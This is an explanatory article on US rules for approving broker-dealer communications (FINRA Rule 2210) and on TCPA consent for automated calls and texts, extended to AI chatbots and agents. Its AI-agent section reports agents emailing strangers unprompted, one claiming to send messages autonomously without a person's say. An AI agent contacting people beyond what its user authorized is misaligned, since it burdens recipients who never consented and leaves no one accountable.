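# Approval and consent before messages are sent: broker-dealer rules, robocall law and AI agents

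## Approval by the sender and consent by the recipient

In the United States, a brokerage firm needs one approval, from a qualified person at the firm, before it can send 3,000 clients a newsletter recommending a bond fund. A company that wants to send an automated marketing text to 3,000 mobile phones must first get each recipient's agreement. Texting someone who never agreed is unlawful even if the message is truthful and polite.

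The brokerage's duty comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) requires a registered principal to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A registered principal is someone at a broker-dealer who has passed a supervisory examination and may approve the work of others. A retail communication is a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, such as a newsletter to 3,000 ordinary clients.

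The marketer's duty comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 federal law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules, which require a stricter, written form of consent for some messages. The law, now in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, bars anyone from calling a mobile phone with an autodialer, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, without "the prior express consent of the called party", except in emergencies and some exempted cases. An autodialer is equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers with a random or sequential number generator, and then dial them. The duty also covers automated texts, according to *FCC Updates TCPA Consent Revocation Rules, Seeks Comment On Further Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader.

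The marketer in this example sends its 3,000 texts with an autodialer. That matters because the TCPA's separate do-not-call restrictions may not cover texts. Law360's *7th Circ. Says TCPA Do-Not-Call Rule Doesn't Cover Texts* reports that a panel of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they do not.

### What each check is for

A principal who approves a newsletter judges its content against the standards in Rule 2210. A firm's communications must be fair and balanced, must give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts about a security, and may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims. If the newsletter promises that a bond fund cannot lose money, the principal should remove that sentence, even if clients enjoy receiving the newsletter.

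A recipient who consents is deciding whether the sender may make contact at all. Congress was explicit that this is a separate matter from content. One of the findings at the head of Congress' *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1991) is that residential subscribers consider automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". If the nuisance is the ringing telephone, better wording cannot cure it, and nobody on the sender's side can waive the objection. (The Act refers to evidence that Congress had compiled but gives no figures from it, so the finding is better evidence of what Congress believed than of how many households felt that way.)

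An approved message can therefore be unwanted. A client who closed her account in irritation may still get next month's newsletter, even though the principal properly approved it. A call can also be misleading even if the recipient consented to it. Someone who agreed to automated calls from a lender may hear a recording that misstates the interest rate. Other laws may cover the misstatement, but the consent requirement does not.

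A sender sometimes needs both approval and consent. If the brokerage sent its newsletter to the same 3,000 clients as an automated text, a principal would have to approve the wording and each client would have to consent to receiving the text.

The principal can read the message before it is sent but has little idea who will mind getting it. The recipient knows that very well, but usually consents before any message exists, and so agrees only to a kind of contact from a particular sender. The principal also works for the firm that hopes to sell the fund, which is an obvious weakness in approval as a protection for the client and one reason the rule comes with outside checks. The recipient has no such conflict and can withdraw consent later, whereas a principal's approval does not lapse because a reader objects.

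The division is not absolute. The TCPA regulates content to a small extent, since a prerecorded message must begin by identifying the caller and must include a telephone number or address. Rule 2210 requires firms to consider the nature of the audience and to give explanations suited to it, but a firm can fully meet that duty to write intelligibly for the client without finding out whether the client wanted to hear from it.

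### How the brokerage rule came about

The requirement to approve communications before use is older than FINRA. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had its own Rule 2210, and the amendment history printed below the current rule goes back to 1980. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29*, the NASD rule required a principal to approve each advertisement, each item of "sales literature" and each reprint of an independent article before the firm used it. Sales literature included brochures, form letters and the scripts that salespeople read over the telephone. The New York Stock Exchange had a similar approval rule for its member firms.

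The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, approved a consolidated set of rules that took effect on 4 February 2013. The new Rule 2210 reduced six categories of communication to three and removed the stock exchange's parallel requirement, but still required a principal's approval.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC must approve any changes. On 15 October 2026, for instance, the SEC approved an amendment to Rule 2210 that allows firms to show projected performance and targeted returns to suitable audiences, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. That July, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) had proposed a larger change, which would let firms decide for themselves which retail communications need a principal's approval before use. This change would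 also need SEC approval.

### How the consent rule came about

Congress passed the TCPA in response to the growth of telemarketing. By its count, more than 300,000 solicitors were calling more than 18 million Americans every day, and telephone sales had reached $435 billion in 1990, more than four times the 1984 level. More than half the states already had laws restricting telemarketing, but telemarketers could evade them by calling from another state.

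Congress also found that the technology for avoiding automated calls was costly, was not available everywhere, or put too much of the burden on the consumer. It concluded that banning automated and prerecorded calls to the home, except with the recipient's consent or in an emergency, was "the only effective means" of protecting consumers.

Congress set a weaker rule for sales calls in general, including those that a live salesperson dials and speaks. It told the FCC to compare ways for households to object, among them company do-not-call lists and a single national database. A live salesperson could therefore call until the household objected, while automated and prerecorded calls required permission first. Congress did not explicitly justify the difference in its findings. It described telemarketing in general as a possible invasion of privacy and a source of nuisance calls, but it said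 only about automated and prerecorded calls that people object to them regardless of the message or who is behind it.

President George H. W. Bush signed the bill with reservations on 20 December 1991. In his *Statement Signing Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), he praised its aim of protecting privacy but recalled that his administration had opposed it because it might lead to unnecessary regulation. He said he was signing it because the FCC would have "ample authority to preserve legitimate business practices", such as automated calls from businesses to their existing customers.

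The FCC has been adjusting the balance ever since. Its most recent order, adopted on 30 September 2026, changes how recipients withdraw consent and takes effect on 25 November, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules*.

Enforcement also differs. FINRA supervises its members and can spot-check their communications, while the TCPA lets recipients sue. They can recover their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the award if the violation was willful or knowing. If none of the 3,000 people in the example had consented, each could sue, and the marketer could owe a total of $1.5 million, or $4.5 million if the court tripled the award.

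### Reviewing one message, a class of messages or a whole system

A person on the sender's side can control messages at several levels, and the work this takes depends heavily on which level the sender chooses.

Action-level sign-off is a person's approval of one particular message before it is sent. For example, a junior broker drafts an email to a widow about her late husband's account, and a supervisor reads it before it leaves the firm. If the account figure is wrong, the supervisor may catch the error before it does any harm.

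A person can also review a class of messages at once by approving a template, script or campaign that will produce many messages. For example, a principal approves a form letter with blanks for the client's name and the date of a seminar, and brokers then send it several hundred times. FINRA applies a related idea to its filing requirements. A firm need not file a communication with FINRA staff if it is based on a template the firm has already filed and the only changes are updated statistics and certain factual passages, such as an account of what markets did during the period. This does not exempt the firm from the principal's approval. Limiting the changes makes the filing exemption reasonable, because a new quarterly figure in a reviewed table carries little risk, whereas a new sales argument in the same template is in substance a new message.

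The principal who approves the 3,000-client newsletter reads the exact words that will go out, so this is action-level sign-off. But one approval covers all 3,000 clients, because under Rule 2210 the principal approves the communication rather than each delivery of it. Approving every message is practical for a brokerage largely because one message can have thousands of readers.

System-level review means approving and monitoring the system or procedure that produces messages, rather than approving each message. Rule 2210 already permits this for messages that go only to institutional investors, such as banks and insurance companies. The firm must have written procedures for review by a principal. If those procedures let some messages out without prior review, the firm must also train its staff in them, document the training, watch for breaches and keep evidence that it has done all this.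 Similarly, FINRA says that tools that write communications with generative AI can form part of a reasonable supervisory system "provided they are vetted, tested and monitored". Testing can remove many faults in advance, but the weakness of system-level review is that monitoring finds the rest in messages that people have already received.

### Messages from AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, a browser or a telephone line to carry out tasks, taking several steps without instruction for each. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* distinguishes agents, which take action to complete work, from chatbots, which answer questions. Agents sometimes write to people, and a message is external if the agent sends it to someone other than its user or the user's own organisation. For example, an email asking a dentist to move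 the user's appointment is external, but a reminder to the user about the appointment is internal.

By the autumn of 2026, such messages were reaching people who had no connection with the sender. Many came from iLands, a platform launched that July on which users create agents with their own identities, memories and goals. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration*, which relays a report in *Nature*, says that Jeff Sebo of New York University received more than 50 messages from iLands agents in one week. Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology received an email from an AI requesting data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The AI disclosed that it was an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett declined because the data were sensitive and he could not tell where they would end up.

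It is often unclear to what extent a person authorized such an email. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced one whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent with its own mail server, "sending this myself". That may be true, but the email alone is poor evidence of who wrote it. Jonas Kgomo writes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that an iLands agent offered him market research, and that he could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had contacted him on a person's behalf. He also wondered who would take responsibility if he replied.

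Neither US regime covers most of these emails, because Rule 2210 binds broker-dealers and the TCPA deals with calls, texts and faxes. However, Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) counts AI-generated calls among those with an artificial or prerecorded voice, so an agent's user generally needs a stranger's consent before the agent calls that person's mobile phone using a synthetic voice.

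The obvious safeguard is for the agent's user to read each message before it is sent. In the terms of the older law, this is approval by the sender, and it does not provide the recipient's consent. The owners of the iLands agents could have approved all 50 of those messages, and Sebo would still not have asked for any of them. He might well have received fewer, though, because owners who must read everything their agents send will probably send less.

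The same burden falls on useful messages. An agent can write 3,000 different emails as easily as a brokerage can send 3,000 copies of one newsletter, but a person who spends a minute on each email needs 50 hours to read them all. Should a person still approve each message an agent sends to an outsider, or is approving the template, or testing and monitoring the agent, enough for some messages?

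## Deciding which broker-dealer messages need approval

A firm has to classify a message before it can tell whether a principal must approve it. Rule 2210 sorts written messages to outsiders, including electronic ones, into three categories, based on who receives the message and how many recipients there are. Only one category normally needs a principal's approval before use.

| Category | Who receives the message | How the firm must supervise it |
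|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A registered principal approves it before use, unless an exception applies |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | The firm reviews messages under written procedures, which may allow review after sending |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | A registered principal reviews messages under written procedures, which may allow review after sending |

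The general content standards are the same for all three categories of message. Neither a broker emailing one client nor a firm running an advertisement may promise a guaranteed profit. A firm that puts a message in the wrong category might skip a check, but the ban on misleading content still applies.

A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, with or without an account at the firm. Under FINRA's definition, institutional investors include government bodies, other broker-dealers and their registered staff, and many retirement plans with at least 100 participants. A letter to the trustees of a 5,000-member plan can be an institutional communication, but the same letter to the members is a retail communication because plan participants are retail investors.

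A firm may not treat a message as institutional if it has reason to believe that the recipient will pass it on to retail investors. FINRA explains in its FAQ on Rule 2210 that the mere ability to forward an email does not give the firm reason to believe this. The firm need not investigate what each recipient does with a message. It should have procedures to discourage forwarding, such as a label restricting the message to institutions, and it must follow up any warning signs. If it learns that a pension fund has been passing the firm's emails to retail investors, it must treat later emails to that fund as retail communications until it reasonably concludes that the practice has stopped.

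Correspondence has the lightest requirements, but a firm's procedures must still identify customer complaints, instructions, and messages about customers' money and securities, among other things. If staff may send correspondence before anyone reviews it, the firm has the same training and follow-up duties as for institutional messages. The junior broker's email to the widow in the earlier example is correspondence because it has one recipient. Rule 2210 therefore does not itself require the supervisor to read it first, although the firm may decide that somebody should.

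### Counting to 25

Suppose a broker emails 15 retail investors on 3 March to recommend a bond fund, and sends the same email to 12 more on 20 March. Each batch would be correspondence on its own. But 27 retail investors have received the email within 30 days, so it is a retail communication, and a principal should have approved it before use.

When the broker first used the email on 3 March, it had only 15 recipients, but on a literal reading of the rule, the second batch makes the first a violation too. At minimum, she needed approval before sending the second. A firm can avoid this problem by asking brokers beforehand how many people they expect to write to over the next month, or by having a principal approve any sales email that a broker might reuse.

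She could also have waited until 2 April to send the second batch. The 30-day period that starts on 3 March ends on 1 April, so no 30-day period would have contained both batches. A 30-day period can span two calendar months, so 15 recipients on 20 March and 12 on 8 April also count together as 27, even though neither month's total exceeds 25.

The threshold therefore limits how many people receive a message in any 30-day period, not the total number who eventually receive it. A broker who sends one email to 25 new people every 30 days will reach about 300 in a year without the email becoming a retail communication. The definition is based on the number of recipients, with no separate allowance for each sender, so two brokers at one firm who each send the same email to 14 people should add their lists together.

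Institutional recipients do not count toward the 25. An email to 200 banks is an institutional communication. If the firm adds 15 retail investors to the list, the email becomes correspondence, and if it adds 26, the email becomes a retail communication.

A firm can also reach the threshold without sending anything, because the definition covers messages the firm "made available". A page on a public website is available to far more than 25 retail investors, even if only three read it.

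### Retail communications that do not need approval

Some messages that pass the threshold still do not need a principal's approval before use. Under paragraph (b)(1)(C) of the rule, a firm can skip this approval if another broker-dealer has already filed the material with FINRA and received a letter from FINRA's staff stating that it appears consistent with the applicable standards. For example, if a company that distributes a mutual fund files a brochure and receives such a letter, 50 brokerages can give the brochure to their clients without each approving it. The brokerages must not materially alter the brochure or use it in a way that conflicts with the conditions in the letter.

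FINRA has explained what counts as a material alteration for a similar exception, which spares firms from filing the same material twice. A new colour scheme, a layout for mobile phones and a fund's new name are not material. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-39*, its 2011 guidance on social media, gives changes to the description of a product's advantages or risks as its example of alterations that would typically need fresh approval. A brokerage that shortened the risk paragraph in the fund's brochure would probably need to have it approved again.

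Paragraph (b)(1)(D) removes the approval requirement for three more kinds of retail communication if the firm supervises them as it does correspondence. One is a narrow group of messages that fall outside FINRA's definition of a research report and make no financial or investment recommendation. Another is posts in an online interactive forum, which raise enough difficulties that they are discussed separately below.

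The third is any message that makes no financial or investment recommendation and does not otherwise promote a product or service of the firm. A note to 3,000 clients about what the stock market did on Tuesday qualifies, if the firm does not use it to sell anything. So does a factual explanation of how an individual retirement account works. FINRA says a notice telling members of a workplace retirement plan that one fund will replace another is generally not promotional. But if the firm adds a headline promoting the new fund, or performance figures that no pension law requires, FINRA no longer treats the notice as exempt from filing. The exception from approval uses the same words as the filing exemption, so the notice should then need a principal's approval as well.

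B2B Rocket, a vendor of email outreach tools, tells brokerages that this exception lets them supervise an email to "tens of thousands of people" like ordinary correspondence if it is not promotional. It recommends congratulating the recipient on some recent news and asking for a 15-minute call. The exception does have no upper limit on recipients, but a brokerage that asks thousands of strangers for a call is presumably hoping to sell them something. FINRA's exemption for market commentary applies only if the firm does not use it to promote a product or service. A firm that followed the vendor's advice would be taking a risk, and the vendor is unlikely to be held responsible.

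FINRA can exempt a firm from the approval requirement for good cause. But if a firm chooses to file a message with FINRA, a principal must approve it first, even if the message would otherwise be exempt.

### Static and interactive posts

The forum exception depends on the difference between static content, which stays up until its owner changes it, and interactive content, which is part of a real-time conversation. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-06*, from 2010, gives a profile page as an example of static content and posts on Twitter and Facebook as examples of interactive content. The notice predates the current rule and uses older names for the categories, but its treatment of interactive posts still applies.

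The exception is based on a comparison with unscripted speech, which nobody can approve in advance. In 1999 FINRA's predecessor decided that a broker in an internet chat room was in the same position as one speaking to a room of investors. The comparison works well for a chat room but less well for a modern social media page, where a broker may spend an hour composing a post that then stays up for years.

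A principal must approve a broker's static posts before they go up, but the firm can supervise interactive posts like correspondence. Suppose a broker writes on her professional page, "Rates are falling. Our municipal bond fund is a good home for money you won't need for five years." Only she can edit the post, and it stays up until she removes it, which suggests that it is static. But visitors can comment on it and share it, and she answers their questions within minutes. FINRA accepts that such a post could count as interactive.

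Whether the post counts as interactive depends on how and why the broker uses it. If she pins it to the top of her profile and leaves it there, it works as a standing advertisement. If she wrote it to start a discussion and takes part in that discussion, she has a stronger case for calling it interactive. Merely editing the post every morning would not help, because interactivity depends on an exchange with other people, and FINRA does not regard frequent updating as interaction.

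A post can also change category. If the broker copies one of her answers from the comments into the "About" section of her page, the answer becomes static and needs approval, as FINRA explained in 2011.

A live online meeting can include both prepared material that needs prior approval and spontaneous material that doesn't. In an example from FINRA, a broker addressing more than 25 retail investors posts a file in the meeting's chat to promote a new mutual fund. A principal must have approved the file beforehand. If the broker instead answers a question by drawing a diagram of the difference between a stock and a bond on the shared whiteboard, the drawing doesn't need prior approval.

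A firm can require approval even for posts that the exception covers. In 2010 FINRA suggested that firms consider banning interactive posts that recommend a specific product unless a principal has approved the content. A firm that followed this advice would get approval for the bond fund post and would not need to decide whether it was static. For the rest of its interactive content, a firm can review a sample afterwards or use software to search for suspicious words. FINRA now says that the distinction between static and interactive content has become difficult to apply, and in July 2026 it proposed abolishing the distinction.

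### When a firm answers for other people's words

If a customer writes on a brokerage's page that its bond fund "can't lose," FINRA generally does not treat the comment as the firm's communication, even though the firm could not lawfully make that claim itself. A principal therefore does not have to approve the comment, and the content standards do not apply to it. The firm can become responsible for it in two ways, both of which FINRA took from SEC guidance on hyperlinks.

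Entanglement means the firm helped prepare the content or paid for it. A brokerage that pays a popular video maker to praise its trading app is entangled with the video, and must make sure the video is clearly identified as an advertisement and carries the firm's name. Adoption means the firm explicitly or implicitly endorsed or approved content that someone else had already made.

Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-18*, from 2017, a broker adopts a customer's flattering comment just by liking or sharing it. The comment must then meet the same standards as the broker's own words, including the rules on testimonials, and the firm must supervise it and keep a record of it. A firm that shares a newspaper article also adopts the article.

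FINRA does not hold a firm that shares an article responsible for the pages the article links to, unless the firm has influence or control over those pages or the article is little more than a list of links. Nor does a firm adopt an independent website by keeping a permanent link to it, as long as the link stays available whether or not the site is flattering and still works if the site changes. For example, a firm that links to a newspaper's markets page all year has not adopted what the page says, but it does adopt a favourable article that it picks out from the same newspaper. In either case, the firm may not link to a site that it knows, or has reason to know, is false or misleading.

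FINRA also lets firms remove or correct some third-party content without becoming responsible for the rest. A firm that deletes offensive comments does not adopt the ones it leaves, and a broker who asks an online directory to correct her telephone number does not become responsible for the listing. Otherwise, firms would have a reason to leave abuse and errors in place. But if a firm places its logo prominently on someone else's site, FINRA holds the firm responsible for the entire site.

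Adoption and entanglement determine only whether a communication is treated as the firm's. To decide whether it needs approval, the firm must still count the audience and check the exceptions, as it would for material it wrote itself.

### Chatbots

FINRA applies the same categories to messages written by software. In its 2024 reminder on generative AI, FINRA described its rules as technologically neutral, and its FAQ states that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. In an answer posted on 10 May 2024, FINRA added that chatbot messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on "the nature and number of persons receiving" them.

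This is easy to apply if the chatbot gives everyone the same stored answer. Suppose 40 retail customers ask in one month what an expense ratio is, and all receive the same paragraph. That paragraph is a retail communication, but it needs no prior approval because it promotes nothing. If 40 customers ask where to put their savings and all receive a paragraph recommending the firm's bond fund, a principal must approve that paragraph before the chatbot uses it.

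A chatbot that composes a new answer for each customer is harder to classify. *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, an analysis by the US law firm RumbergerKirk, concludes that an individual exchange between a retail investor and a chatbot is likely correspondence, while standard responses that reach more than 25 retail investors in a month are likely retail communications. The law firm's reading of the definitions is sensible, but it isn't FINRA's. Under this reading, a broker-dealer could also avoid needing approval for its recommendation of the bond fund by letting the chatbot rephrase it for each customer.

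### Four hundred versions of one pitch

The same difficulty is greater when the firm starts the conversation. Suppose a brokerage tells an AI tool to recommend a bond fund to each of 400 retail investors. Within a week, the tool writes 400 emails that make the same case for the fund, each worded differently. If each email counts as separate correspondence, the firm can send them all and review a sample later, but if they count as copies of one retail communication, a principal should approve it before the firm sends any.

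The argument for treating these texts as correspondence is that the definition depends on how many people receive a communication, and each text has one recipient. Brokers have long written to clients individually about the fund they were selling that month, and nobody would normally call a broker's 30 separate letters one communication just because they recommended the same fund.

The argument for counting such messages as one retail communication is that FINRA does not always treat a reworded message as a new one. If only material changes require fresh approval, a version with immaterial changes is presumably the same communication, and the firm should add its recipients to the total. On this view, 400 emails that differ only in the greeting and a sentence about the recipient's home town are plainly one retail communication. FINRA also treats a seminar script as a retail communication if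 brokers use it with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, although a speaker may depart from the script a little each time. The instructions that the brokerage gave its AI tool resemble a script in some ways, but the tool chooses its own words, whereas a speaker mostly reads out the words that the principal approved.

The closest FINRA guidance is on templates. In 2011, FINRA allowed firms to have a principal approve a template for statistics on a website and then add new figures without further approval, provided they had procedures to verify the data and correct errors. An AI tool that rewrites the whole email may also change the sentence about risk, and FINRA expects a principal to approve that kind of change.

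If the tool changes only the greetings, the 400 emails are one retail communication and need approval. But if it also rewrites the description of the fund's risks, each email is arguably a new communication to one recipient, and therefore correspondence. The firm would then avoid prior approval by letting the software rewrite the part of the message that most needs checking.

FINRA's published guidance does not settle the question. The definitions contain no test for when two similar texts are the same communication. The chatbot answer bases the category on the number of recipients but does not explain how to count them when the wording varies. In its July 2026 notice, FINRA acknowledged that firms find the approval requirement hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because the standard depends on how widely a message is sent and whether it promotes something. It added that the speed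 and volume of these messages increase the difficulty.

If the 400 emails all make the same pitch, they seem better read as one retail communication. The brokerage made one decision to sell one fund to 400 people, and a mistake in its instructions could reach all of them. A firm could still reasonably argue the opposite from the literal wording of the definition, and FINRA could settle this by adding a sentence to its FAQ.

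In the meantime, a cautious firm can have a principal approve fixed paragraphs on the fund's merits, costs and risks, and let the tool write only the greeting and a line or two about the recipient. The principal then reads one set of paragraphs instead of 400 emails, which would take nearly seven hours at a minute each. The firm still has to check what the tool adds, because telling a client that she cannot lose money breaks the content standards whichever category the email belongs to.

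## Giving the approval and recording it

Suppose a brokerage wants to start advertising its municipal bond fund in a newspaper and on its website on Monday 4 May 2026. The fund buys bonds issued by US states and cities. A broker drafts the text: "Our fund will pay you 5% a year, tax-free. That beats any savings account." Below it she adds a chart of the fund's performance over the past year, and she writes in a small-type footnote that bond prices can fall. The advertisement promotes a product to the public, so a principal must approve it before it runs.

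### Who may approve it

The principal must hold a registration that covers the product. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* (Rule 1220) defines a principal as someone who actively helps manage a firm's securities business, for example by supervising brokers, or who does work that FINRA's rules reserve for principals. It divides principals into categories by what they may supervise.

A General Securities Principal has one of the broadest registrations. Someone new to the industry usually passes three exams to get it, two to become a broker and one to supervise. An Investment Company and Variable Contracts Products Principal has a narrower registration, limited to products such as mutual funds and variable annuities. Either could approve the bond fund advertisement.

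If the firm advertised a business development company instead, the second principal could not approve the advertisement. These companies, which invest in smaller businesses, do not register as investment companies, though investors may see little difference between buying their shares and buying a fund. FINRA therefore requires the approver to be registered as a general principal or sales supervisor, or in some cases for direct participation programs, which pass their income and tax consequences directly to investors.

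A supervisory analyst, who has passed a separate exam, may approve research reports on stocks and bonds. She may also approve certain other research communications if she has technical expertise in the product. She could approve an analyst's report on a city's bonds, but one of the other principals must approve an advertisement for the fund because it is not research.

The broker who drafted the advertisement should not approve it, even if she is a principal herself. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* (Rule 3110) requires firms to have procedures that stop supervisors from supervising their own activities or the people who decide their pay. A sole proprietor with no colleagues cannot comply, so the firm must document why and how it supervises the work instead. These procedures reduce the approver's conflict of interest but don't remove it.

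### What the approver checks

The approver should first delete "will pay you 5% a year", because Rule 2210 generally bans predictions of performance. The rule also bans any suggestion that past performance will recur, so changing the sentence to "returned 5% last year, and there's more to come" would not help.

If states or cities tax the fund's income, an advertisement that calls the income "tax-free" must disclose this or otherwise make clear that the income is free only from federal income tax.

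The firm is unlikely to have evidence about every savings account, so its comparison with "any" savings account is probably unwarranted. The advertisement must also disclose all material differences between the fund and savings accounts, including their safety, costs and insurance. Savings accounts usually have federal deposit insurance, while the fund has none and can lose value.

The warning about bond prices is accurate but in the wrong place. A firm may put information in a footnote only if doing so does not hinder the investor's understanding. The risk of losing money is too important to put in small type under a claim about returns, so the approver should move it into the main text.

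Because the chart shows a mutual fund's performance, the advertisement must also include standardized returns that the SEC prescribes, the maximum sales charge and the fund's total annual expenses before any temporary discount. If the fund normally charges 0.9% a year but is waiving 0.4%, the advertisement must show 0.9%. In a newspaper, these figures must appear in a prominent text box. The firm's name must also be prominent.

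After these changes, the text might read: "Our fund invests in the bonds of US states and cities. Its income is free from federal income tax, but your state may tax it. The fund's price can fall, and you could lose money." This is a weaker sales pitch, but a reader is less likely to mistake the fund for a savings account.

Some of these checks are mechanical, such as whether the text box is missing. Others require judgment, because Rule 2210 requires balance but doesn't specify how much text about risk is enough to balance a claim about returns. Two competent principals could disagree about whether one sentence on losses is enough.

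### The exception for projected performance

FINRA will relax the ban on predictions when an amendment that the SEC approved on 15 October 2026 takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to the entry for Regulatory Notice 26-24 in FINRA's *Notices*. Until then, firms have only the rule's older exceptions. They may illustrate a mathematical principle, such as by showing that $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes $1,629 after ten years, as long as they do not present this as a prediction for an investment. The other exceptions cover certain investment analysis tools and price targets in research reports.

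The amendment will not permit the promise in the draft advertisement. A firm that uses projections must have written procedures to ensure that the projections are relevant to the audience's likely finances and investment objectives. Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) explains that this generally rules out material for a mass audience. FINRA expects firms to send projections only to investors who have the expertise to understand the projections' limits and the resources to analyze them independently. For example, a broker could show a private fund's 12% target return to a pension fund with its own analysts, if the presentation explained the assumptions and risks behind the target.

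Supporters of the change argue that the old ban withheld little from such investors, who already get projections from investment advisers and directly from funds, and that it gave funds a reason to avoid selling through broker-dealers. The law firm Goodwin makes a similar case in Legal 500's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns In Private Fund Marketing* (2026). The firm is hardly neutral, since its clients had complained about the ban and it organized a group of lawyers in 2021 to press for the amendment.

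PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed the change, arguing that projections of future returns are inherently misleading in most circumstances. Restricting the audience partly answers this objection, because a pension fund's analysts can test an assumption that most newspaper readers would have to take on trust. But it doesn't make the projections more accurate, and it relies on firms to judge correctly who can evaluate them.

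That judgment is harder than applying a ban. Neither an investor's wealth nor an interest in high returns is enough to decide it. Until now, an approver could usually find a forbidden projection by reading the text, but from February she will also need to know who will receive it.

FINRA dropped a proposed requirement that firms have a "reasonable basis" for the assumptions behind a projection, but the general content standards still forbid unreasonable projections, and firms must record the source of each projection. National Law Review concludes that a firm should evaluate the source but need not independently verify every assumption.

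### What goes into the archive

Suppose the principal approves the corrected advertisement on 27 April and the firm runs it until 31 July. Rule 2210 requires the firm to keep these records:

| Required record | Entry for the bond fund advertisement |
|---|---|
| A copy of the communication | The newspaper and website versions as published |
| Dates of first and last use | 4 May and 31 July 2026 |
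| Approver and date of approval | The principal's name, 27 April 2026 |
| Source of any chart, table or illustration | The fund's price and dividend records for the year |

If the advertisement also compared the fund's performance with that of other funds, the firm would have to keep a copy of the comparison. If no principal approved a retail or institutional communication before the firm used it, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it, so investigators can still find a person to question.

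Rule 2210 takes its retention period from the SEC's Rule 17a-4(b), which requires firms to keep records for at least three years, easily accessible for the first two. A cautious firm would count the three years from the last time the communication was used. Otherwise, if a web page stayed up for four years, the firm could discard the record of its approval while the page was still up.

These records show who approved the advertisement and when, but they are weak evidence of how carefully the principal read it. A principal who spent an hour checking the chart and one who clicked "approve" after ten seconds could leave identical entries. A firm that wants better evidence can also keep the rejected drafts and the principal's comments, which would show that she removed the 5% promise.

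### Filing with FINRA

The firm must also send the advertisement to FINRA because it promotes a specific mutual fund. An established firm has 10 business days after first use to file it, so the deadline is 18 May. The filing must include the principal's name, title and registration number, and the date of approval.

FINRA's staff might therefore not see the advertisement until two weeks after the public did. If the principal had missed the 5% promise, some readers could already have bought the fund because of it. For most established firms, the principal's approval is the only required check before investors see the message.

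The same deadline applies to retail communications about some other products, including exchange-traded funds and many structured products (investments whose returns depend on something else, such as a stock index). But firms do not need to file most advertisements for their general services. A brokerage that advertises its trading app without promoting a particular fund would normally need only the principal's approval.

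Firms in their first year of FINRA membership face a stricter rule and must file retail communications for websites, newspapers, television and other public media at least 10 business days before using them. To run the bond fund advertisement on 4 May, a new firm would have to file it by 20 April, and the principal would have to approve it first.

Even established firms must file two kinds of retail communication with FINRA before using them. The first is material about security futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a security at a later date. The second is fund material containing a performance ranking that the firm or the fund's managers invented, or one that is not generally published. For example, a firm that ranked its bond fund first among "cautious funds for teachers", a category it had invented, would have to file the advertisement and the underlying data, and could not use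 the advertisement until it had made any changes FINRA required.

If FINRA finds that a firm has departed from the communications standards, it may also require the firm to file some or all of its communications 10 business days before use. The firm has 21 days to request a hearing before the order takes effect.

A firm may describe material that has been through this process as "Reviewed by FINRA" or "FINRA Reviewed", but may not suggest that FINRA endorses the fund.

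### Reviewing messages after they are sent

For brokers' individual emails, Rule 3110 lets the firm decide, according to risk, how much to review and when, because reading every email could take too long. If 20 brokers each sent 50 emails a day, a principal who spent a minute on each would need nearly 17 hours to read one day's emails. The firm's procedures must still identify complaints and the other sensitive subjects described earlier.

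Random sampling is much better at catching a repeated violation than an isolated one. Suppose the principal reads a random 5% of each day's 1,000 emails and recognizes every violation she reads. If two of one day's emails promise a guaranteed return, the chance that she reads at least one of them is only about 10%. If brokers send two such emails every day for 20 working days, the chance that she finds at least one rises to about 87%.

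A firm can improve these odds by searching every email for words such as "guarantee" and sampling more heavily from brokers with past complaints. Even then, the client has usually read the email before the principal does, so the firm can only send a correction or compensate the client.

Rule 3110 is more explicit than Rule 2210 about evidence of review. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took over a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal may delegate parts of the work to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. The firm must keep the correspondence for the same period as its advertisements, and its records must show who wrote and who reviewed each outgoing message.

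A firm can also review institutional communications after sending them. If it emailed a description of the bond fund to 200 banks, a principal could check the email the following week. A false claim in the email would still be a violation, even if the firm had followed its review procedures.

### Influencers whose posts nobody approved

In March 2024, FINRA fined M1 Finance, a Chicago brokerage with an investing app, $850,000 over posts by social media influencers it had paid. In the settlement, *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2024), M1 accepted FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them. FINRA called the case the first formal disciplinary action over a firm's supervision of influencers.

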